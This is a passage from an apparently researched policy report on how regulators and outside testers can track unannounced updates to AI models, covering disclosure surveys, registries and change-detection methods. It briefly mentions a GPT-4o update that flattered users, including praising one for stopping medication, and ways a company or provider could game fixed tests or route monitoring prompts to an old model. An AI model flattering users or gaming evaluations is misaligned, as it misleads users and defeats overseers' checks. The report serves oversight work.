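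The British law's coverage also depends on how people reach the model. It covers Grok's replies on X because other users can see them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in xAI's separate Grok app. Later that month the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced plans to bring chatbots under the Act, according to City AM.

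Even for services it covers, the Act addresses illegal content and harm to children. The February instruction to ignore certain sources involved neither, so Ofcom would probably have had no case. The DSA's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes election manipulation, which at least gives the Commission a basis for asking about political slant.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February 2026. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. Data protection law therefore applies to the developer, which Ofcom could not pursue over the separate app. But the law protects people whose data a company uses, and offers little protection to someone who only receives a slanted answer.

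A request from a regulator may bring about change quickly. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the regulator said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

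## What nine companies disclose about their updates

Users noticed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok within days, and the publicity led both companies to explain what had changed. Most updates attract far less attention, so outsiders depend on what companies routinely publish. Two surveys have examined how much companies disclose. The Future Society read companies' changelogs (their public lists of changes) and judged how much risk the updates carried. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether an outsider could tell which version of a model a company was serving and whether anyone had tested that version.

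### The updates companies announced

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society studied 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight archetypes, or typical kinds of change, and compared each with the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice. Systemic risk here means widespread harm that can follow from a model's reach, its complexity and the number of other products that depend on it. The researchers judged that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety and security.

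The researchers classified updates by kind and did not test whether each one had made a model more dangerous, so the 61.1% is closer to the share of updates that deserve further review. An update could count because it added a feature, improved an ability or brought the model to more people. When DeepMind launched its Gemini app on iPhones, for example, the model itself may not have changed. Neither percentage works out to a whole number of updates out of 143, so the researchers presumably used a different total, which the article does not give.

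The study also found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A safety report published at launch can therefore understate a model's abilities within months.

The Future Society wants scrutiny to depend on the kind of update. A company would do a full risk assessment when it expands a model's capabilities, adds a feature such as web search or extends the model to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would need a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. This would spare companies a lot of pointless testing. But OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and under these rules it could have classed the update as a minor improvement. The Future Society also recommends monitoring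 how updates affect behaviour over time, which would have had a better chance of catching the flattery this update introduced.

A study of changelogs can only include changes that companies chose to list. Finding the changes they left out requires comparing the changelogs with other evidence.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall drew up 29 questions about how companies number their versions, describe changes, retire old models and connect safety tests to particular versions. They used public information to answer the questions for nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, services such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI that run other companies' models. Their evidence came from documentation, terms of service, ordinary API responses and archived web pages going back a year. They supported each score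 with a source and a quotation, and when all nine companies scored zero on a question, they looked for counterexamples.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23. Cohere, with 22, had a slightly higher percentage (62.9% against 62.2%) because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8.

The totals are less informative than the individual answers. A company can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but only one for naming the exact version it tested. OpenAI had the highest total even though it did not earn the point for naming the version.

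| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Descriptions of changes in how existing models behave | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Notices of changes relevant to safety | 2 |
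| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Companies announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. Only three or four of the nine companies describe such changes. The exact number is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give it as four in a sentence but as 3/9 in the score beside it.

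Besides secrecy, uncertainty can also explain why companies disclose little about their updates. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted on his blog, said that training a model can be "more discovery than invention" and that the company often doesn't know exactly what will come out. He said OpenAI had long wanted to describe the differences between models but feared that a shallow account would give false confidence. That is a fair reason to leave out a confident description of how a model now behaves, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave out the fact that it changed something on a given day, which it usually knows.

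Updates to chatbots are harder to track than updates to APIs. Seven of the nine companies run both. Of these, only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its developer changelog, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. An official who finds a fault in a company's chatbot therefore can't tell whether a bank or school using that company's API is affected too.

One person assigned all the Scorecard's scores. A co-author later audited the evidence for consistency but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. Meta's low score may be partly due to restricted access to its API during the study. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, so a company that keeps detailed internal records of every update could still score badly.

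*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader survey, gives some support to the general picture. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, though Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all dropped sharply. Abraham and Bucknall cite the index as evidence that disclosure after release is especially weak. However, Wan and colleagues single out information about how people use models and what effects the models have, which is different from a record of changes. The Scorecard does not cover IBM, which scored 95 on the index, so the best current practice may be better than the Scorecard suggests.

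*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) already gave credit for a versioning system that guarantees the model is unchanged as long as its version number stays the same, and for a changelog that describes each change clearly enough for a technical reader.

### Linking a safety test to the model in use

Abraham and Bucknall considered a chain of custody complete only if the safety evaluation identified a unique model version, the company kept that version available through its API, and the published method was detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test. They then asked whether anyone could confirm that the model the company serves today is the one that was evaluated.

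OpenAI published a lot about GPT-5, but not enough for an auditor to link its test results to a specific release and the policies that governed it. The system card, the safety report that accompanied the release, runs to forty pages and gives safety scores by category for several variants. It lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but API customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced its scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so an auditor can't tell which revision governed the tested system. OpenAI's restrictions on competitors' use of its service may also hinder an auditor who wants to rerun the tests.

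If the auditor runs them anyway and gets a worse score than the one on the card, the model may have deteriorated, the auditor may have tested a different snapshot, or OpenAI may have tested the model with different filters. The auditor cannot tell from the published information which explanation is right, and OpenAI could reasonably dispute any of them.

Anthropic comes closest to solving the problem. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 names a fixed model and states that the company tested the final released snapshot. But some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores do not describe the model customers use. Outsiders must also trust Anthropic that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the identifier the API returns match the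 ones in the report, because they have no way to check.

A model's availability and behaviour can also depend on which company hosts it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. To save memory, hosts can also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. A regulator that got a developer to withdraw a faulty version would also have to check that every host had withdrawn it.

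Businesses that build on these models have the same problem with their own records. A company might use its logs of an AI agent's past behaviour to estimate the risk of a planned change. *agent-risk* (2026) shows that such an estimate depends on the rest of the system staying the same. If the developer changes the model behind a fixed name without telling anyone, the logs no longer represent the system the company is running.

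### What a content hash can prove

Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character of the file gives a different one. Finding a second file with the same hash, or reconstructing the file from its hash, is practically impossible. A company could therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

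A tester can use a hash to record exactly which version produced a set of results. Replicate also keeps older versions available through its API, so the tester can return to the same one months later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that tying a test to a served model is technically feasible, and that companies that don't make this possible have chosen not to. They make the same argument about Together AI's disclosure of precision.

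The argument is convincing up to a point, but a hash identifies a file and does not prove that a server is running it. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open model from its published weights. With a closed model, somebody would have to inspect the company's servers or trust its software to report the hash accurately. A hash of the weights would not change if the company introduced a new system prompt or filter, so those would need their own hashes. A changed hash also does not show that the model's behaviour changed, since a company may alter a file for harmless technical reasons.

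### Silent changes to safety commitments

Hashes have already helped expose silent changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, in which companies promise when they will test a model for catastrophic risks and what they will do if it proves dangerous. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks and stored a hash of each. Zhu found that companies had replaced nine files with changed text under the same label or at the same web address.

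Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the changes with the companies' own explanations of them. The companies did not disclose 64% of the material changes in those explanations. The share falls to 30% if it is enough for an explanation to name the general area of a change without its direction or substance. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

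These figures call for some caution. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results, and no other person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if a company had strengthened it in one respect and weakened it in another, which raises the share of weakenings. Still, anyone can check the clearest examples, because Zhu published the documents.

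Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change. The EU and California already impose duties on companies that revise their frameworks, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning each promise it altered. Anthropic has published fully marked-up comparisons for several revisions of its main safety policy, which shows that a company can list every change to a document. A model has no text to mark up, so regulators need another way to decide which model changes companies must report.

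### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall object that rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. They propose that three kinds of event should trigger three different duties.

A capability trigger would require the company to fully re-evaluate a model when an update moves its scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes what it refuses to do on a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous new ability. A drift trigger would require the company to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed collection of prompts shift by more than a set amount. A component trigger would require the company to log any change to the system prompt, filters, search system, router, available tools or reasoning budget and disclose it by a deadline, whether or not anyone had measured an effect.

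The component trigger would cover much of what went wrong at xAI and in Claude Code. xAI would have had to disclose the line about Musk and Trump, and Anthropic would have had to disclose the lower default for reasoning. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* gives a broader argument for the trigger. It describes how a company can make a system more capable without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer, surrounding it with better software or giving it access to restricted resources.

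The GPT-4o update is a harder case because OpenAI changed the weights, which are not on the list of components. The update would have needed to set off one of the other two triggers. OpenAI's evaluations had missed the flattery, so the capability trigger might have missed it too. The drift trigger could have registered the change in tone, but it would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation, so the company could have complied and still released the same model. Adding weights to the list of components would at least guarantee notice of every update that changes them.

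Abraham and Bucknall set no numerical thresholds. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) don't either, but their study for the European Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, explains how a regulator could measure the size of a change. Their preferred method is to rate the model on four broad abilities before and after an update, then add up the sizes of the differences. If the ratings go from 4, 4, 3 and 5 to 4, 5, 3 and 4, the distance is 2, even though the average has not changed. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a regulator who always measured from the last fully evaluated version could catch a large change that a company had split into small steps.

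Another method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the score is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. If two versions agree on 85% of questions, and two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 70%, the score is 0.15 divided by 0.30, or 0.5. A score of 1 means complete agreement. This method detects narrower changes than the ratings do, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used.

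Both methods could miss the changes that matter most for shared values. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that what a model tends to do, its propensities, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities too, but leave the method for future work. The more flattering version of GPT-4o could have given the same answers to a mathematics test as its predecessor while praising a user for stopping medication. A test for drift in values would need prompts about such situations, and someone would have to decide which ones to include.

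Once the prompts are fixed, a company can also train or adjust its model until it passes them, while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which they accept would reduce the problem but not remove it. However, a company that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the test was fair. The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on what the company did, not how the model scored, but it would produce a great many reports. The Future Society's categories could help officials decide which to read first.

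### Contracts and a safe harbour for testers

Outside testers need permission to run any of these tests, and they may not have it under the terms of service of six of the nine companies. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. The other three companies, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored below average on the Scorecard, so testers face the most contractual risk when they check the companies that publish the most about their models.

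The companies have a legitimate reason for such clauses, since a competitor could use large numbers of answers to train a rival model. Abraham and Bucknall cite a dispute from the summer of 2025 as evidence that the clauses can affect testing. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had been comparing with its own models on coding, writing and responses to sensitive requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called this industry-standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*), while Anthropic called it a direct violation of its terms. Anthropic also said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute is weak evidence that companies punish independent researchers, because it was between two competitors, but it does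 show that the company that owns a model decides whether a use counts as testing or competition.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. Comparable protections exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

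The usefulness of a safe harbour would depend on its details. If testers had to notify the company beforehand, the company could give their accounts special treatment, so notice after the test would be safer. A ban on commercial purposes would keep out competitors but might also exclude auditing firms that charge for their work. The rule would also have to stop companies from closing testers' accounts, since protection from lawsuits is of little use to researchers who can't log in. A safe harbour would not give anyone access to weights or system prompts. It would mainly help universities, journalists and charities, whose findings regulators often rely on when they have no access of their own.

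### A government registry of models

Governments could also require companies to report to them directly. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of its most advanced models. A developer would register a model before releasing it and supply information such as its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its test results and the developer's plans for monitoring it. Businesses would have to check that any advanced models they used were registered, and developers that failed to comply would face fines based on their turnover. The registry would not involve licences or new safety standards.

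This would give governments a reliable list of models and the company responsible for each. Regulation of many other products starts with such a list. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, keeps a database of medical devices that includes their models and versions. But McKernon and colleagues try to limit the burden on developers in two ways that would hide most updates. Developers would review their entries only twice a year, and they could group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable members.

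The faulty GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, so it could easily have been released and withdrawn between two reviews. DeepSeek put ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months, and the company would have reviewed its entry about three times in that period. A version that flatters users more than the previous one is also not necessarily the most capable model in its family.

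To be useful for overseeing updates, a registry would need to list every version a company serves, with its identifier, hash, dates of service and applicable safety evaluation. It would also need dated records of which snapshot each alias and chatbot used, and of the prompts, filters and routers around the model. Officials could then establish which system a teenager was talking to on a particular evening without relying on the company to reconstruct it for a lawsuit.

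That is far more than the minimal registry McKernon and colleagues have in mind, but a company's software could file most of it automatically. Automatic filing would also cover some changes that the company's managers don't know about. When an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone, the software could have recorded a new hash and the time of the edit, but an official would still have had to see the text to learn what the instruction was.

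## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A registry is only as reliable as what companies file in it. Outsiders can also look for changes themselves by asking a model the same questions at different times and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) does this for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

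### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions directly, down from 21% to 5%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can make a model stop displaying an ability it still has. The programming result was largely due to formatting, because the June version put extra marks around its code, which made the testing website reject it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version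 passed 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the March version.

The result on prime numbers has held up better. The first version of the study used only primes, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and on this balanced set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The two teams may disagree about the March version because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about half were presumably even and easy to recognise, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a prime factor below 30. By June, GPT-4 had also stopped working through the problem in steps, although the prompt told it to, and its average answer had shrunk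 from 638 characters to 4.

The opinion survey is the part of the study most relevant to a model's values, and neither objection applies to it. The survey put 1,506 questions from public opinion polls to each version. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and on 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains little of the change.

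This comparison did not expose a silent update, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots and the researchers knew which one they were testing. To detect an unannounced change, a tester has to repeat the same questions over time and have a rule for deciding when different answers mean the model has changed.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The tester collects a reference set of answers, then uses the same prompts to collect a second set from the service under examination. The tester assumes that both models give each possible answer with the same probability, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the result is below a limit set in advance,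 such as 5%, the tester concludes that the models differ. The limit is also the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes it catches.

If a model's weights are public (an open-weight model), a tester can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the service's. For a closed model, an outsider usually has to compare the service's current answers with its answers from an earlier date. This can reveal a change since then, but not whether the company was serving the right model to begin with.

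Gao and colleagues test whether two sets of answers come from the same model by counting how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If both sets come from one model, an answer from the first set should match answers from the second about as often as it matches others from its own. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as quantisation.

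In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's open-weight Llama models. (An endpoint is one model as one provider offers it.) Eleven gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint they tested at Perplexity failed. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's model than a different model's answers would have. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was among the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses the connection, and the team's code is public, so other testers can check the result.

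In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change, because fine-tuning on one subject had altered the model's answers on another. Later methods can be so simple because a tester doesn't need to guess which subject an update was about.

### How log-probability tracking works

Gao's test is cheap to run once, but running it every hour on a single endpoint would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method reduces that to about $0.14 by recording the probabilities behind a model's first word instead of collecting whole answers.

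A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, typically for 5 to 20 tokens. A one-token reply then comes with up to 20 precise numbers, which contain much more information than the token itself.

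The tester sends a very short prompt, in this case the single letter "x", and requests one token of output with its log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly from one request to the next even if the model stays the same, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different machines. The tester therefore sends the prompt N times on each occasion and averages the results for each token:

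aᵢ = (sum of token i's log probabilities in the first N replies) / N

bᵢ = (sum of token i's log probabilities in the second N replies) / N

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher. The next step is to average the absolute differences over all k tokens that appeared:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

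Here is an invented example with three tokens and ten requests on each of two days.

| First token of the reply | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| "You" | −2.50 | −2.47 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.30, so S is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 54%.

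Whether 0.10 is a lot depends on how much the numbers normally vary, and a permutation test measures this. The tester mixes all twenty replies together, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. If the model didn't change between Monday and Tuesday, the day of a reply is irrelevant, and random groups should often differ by as much as the real ones. After many such shuffles, the tester calculates:

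p = (shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real S) / (all shuffles)

If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a difference of 0.10 or more, p is 0.004, well below 0.05, and the tester concludes that something changed. If 300 do, p is 0.3 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed a fraction of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared three detection methods by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

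| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions. The two methods clearly differ in cost, which matters because an earlier project that spent $5 a day testing five models four times daily with ordinary benchmarks shut down after 40 days.

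Gao's test does worse in this comparison than in Gao's own simulations, partly because Chauvin and colleagues deliberately included very small changes. Their method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and changes the model's behaviour much less per step. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

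### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, every hour for more than four months in 2025. At 4,536 tests a day, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 227 false alarms daily, so they replaced the permutation test with a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The invented example, with S at 0.10, would have fallen far below the first threshold.

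This rule gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They are only suspected because there was no independent record of what the providers had done. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial, because the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed. With such a high threshold, the rule must also have missed many small changes, so the live results are less sensitive than the laboratory ones.

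Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Their hosts can quantise them or change the software or hardware that runs them, even though the published weights stay the same. Open-weight models' share is high partly because about four fifths of the endpoints sampled belonged to these hosts. Even so, the study's figures work out to about one change per endpoint per year at these hosts, compared with about one per endpoint every four years at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined.

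The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is modest evidence that OpenAI keeps its API snapshots fixed, which a chain of custody would require. It is not evidence about ChatGPT, where OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, during the study. The study did flag a possible change to Azure's copy of GPT-4o, which a regulator monitoring only OpenAI's API would have missed.

### What the method cannot detect

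The method works only where a provider supplies log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and found that 164 (23%) supplied them. These included all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's.

A provider can also refuse the requests. Within a single hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, but not those sent through its own API. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to prevent monitoring, but a small technical rule like this one can easily make monitoring more expensive.

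A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" as a test and send that request to the old model while everyone else gets the new one. Ordinary-looking prompts would make this harder. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use prompts like those of real users and send each one only once. For each prompt, they generate many answers with their own authentic copy of the model and rank the provider's answer among them by how typical it is. If the models match, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest, and if the provider has substituted another model, they bunch together. Because the tester needs a copy of the model, outsiders can use this test only for open-weight models.

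Some changes do not affect the first token. For example, a company could make a model finish its answers sooner at busy times. A monitor on an API would also have missed the Claude Code faults and, presumably, the altered instructions of the Grok bot on X.

An alarm doesn't show what changed, which is the most serious limit for oversight of values. New weights, a new system prompt and a server upgrade can all raise S. A high S doesn't mean the change was important, since a host that reduced numerical precision might raise S more than a company that made its model slightly more flattering. To find out whether a model's values changed, a tester has to ask it about conduct and compare the answers, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

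### A method that needs only the output

In February 2026, members of the same team published a method that does not need log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens.

On border inputs, a tester can detect small changes to a model by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If two tokens' scores differ by d, the higher-scoring token is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. If the scores are exactly tied, each token comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update then raises the first token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to 51%, which a tester would need thousands of requests to notice.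 At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 99%, so a few requests are enough to notice that the other token almost never appears.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change to the model grows without limit if the most likely next tokens are tied, and vanishes if there is a single most likely token. So at low temperature, almost all prompts are useless for detecting small changes, but border inputs, which produce such ties, are extremely sensitive to them.

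Exact ties are fairly common in practice because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate a little between requests, although in theory ties should almost never happen. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish a reference, and sends each one three times at every later check.

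This method detected altered versions of nine open-weight models with an AUC of about 0.9, at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao's test, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at a similar price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking is cheaper and slightly better where it is available, but the new method works on many more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

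That range may be too optimistic for the most advanced models, since the researchers chose low-priced endpoints. The method also fails when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. This happened with two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's service. Many of the models that regulators care about most are reasoning models, so hidden reasoning could be a bigger obstacle than missing log probabilities.

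In a live trial, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public record. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another with about twice as many weights. Two more changes may have had a similar cause, but the others remain unexplained.

Faults that affect only some requests would be harder to catch. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the cause. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The live trial counted a change only if the mix of answers had shifted by at least 50 percentage points on average. A fault in 16% of requests can shift the true mix by at most 16 points, so the trial would probably have missed it.

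### What a regulator could do with an alarm

An alarm gives a regulator the name of an endpoint and an approximate date. The regulator can first check the company's changelog, since the change may already be public, as it was at Together AI. If there is no entry, it can ask the company what changed on that date. Lambda and Nebius were free to turn the researchers down, but they would find it much harder to refuse an authority that can demand information, such as Ofcom. A question about a specific endpoint and date is also harder to answer vaguely than a general request for records.

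A regulator could also use alarms from a monitor to decide when to run expensive tests. A full set of questions about safety and values might cost too much to repeat every day, but a monitor costs cents or a few dollars a year. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a first check that leads to a closer investigation.

Monitoring would be especially useful from the day of an official evaluation, when it could partly substitute for the chain of custody that Abraham and Bucknall found missing. If an alarm sounded a month after the evaluation, the regulator would know that the results might no longer apply. A month without alarms would be evidence, but not proof, that the company was still serving the version it had submitted. Monitoring could also help check whether every host had replaced a faulty version after a regulator ordered its withdrawal.

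A regulator could use a method from October 2026 to find out which model is behind an endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines resellers that may secretly substitute cheaper models. The method repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, letter or colour from a list, and counts the answers. Each model favours different answers, so the counts serve as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, the method usually detected substitutions among 16 models, including recent closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator can then compare the counts with the fingerprints of known models to find the most likely substitute. However, a different system prompt or setting sometimes triggered an alarm even though the model was the same, so a regulator could not accuse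 a reseller of fraud on this evidence alone.

Better evidence would require the company's cooperation or a legal duty. A regulator could require a company to keep the evaluated snapshot running in a secure place as a reference copy. Zhu and colleagues' test would then work for closed models too. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that would work, which checks a provider's output against a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. With the same seed, the two outputs should be nearly identical, so the tester can compare them directly instead of estimating probabilities from many answers. A simpler rule could require companies to give accredited testers log probabilities and to treat the testers' requests the same as other users' requests.

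Staff would cost far more than the tests. Hourly monitoring costs $0.14 per endpoint per year, or about $26 for 189 endpoints. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed in 2025, those endpoints would produce around 160 alarms a year, or three a week, and someone would have to find out what caused each one.

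## The EU AI Act: when an updated model must be reported or reassessed

When a monitoring tool raises an alarm, a regulator has to ask the company what changed. In the European Union, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives this power to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office has had the power since 2 August 2026. How much a developer must report without being asked depends on whether the rules for AI systems or the rules for AI models apply.

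A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as a GPT model, is a component that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies build into their products. The term "substantial modification" applies only to systems, in particular those the Act classes as high-risk because of what people use them for.

### High-risk systems

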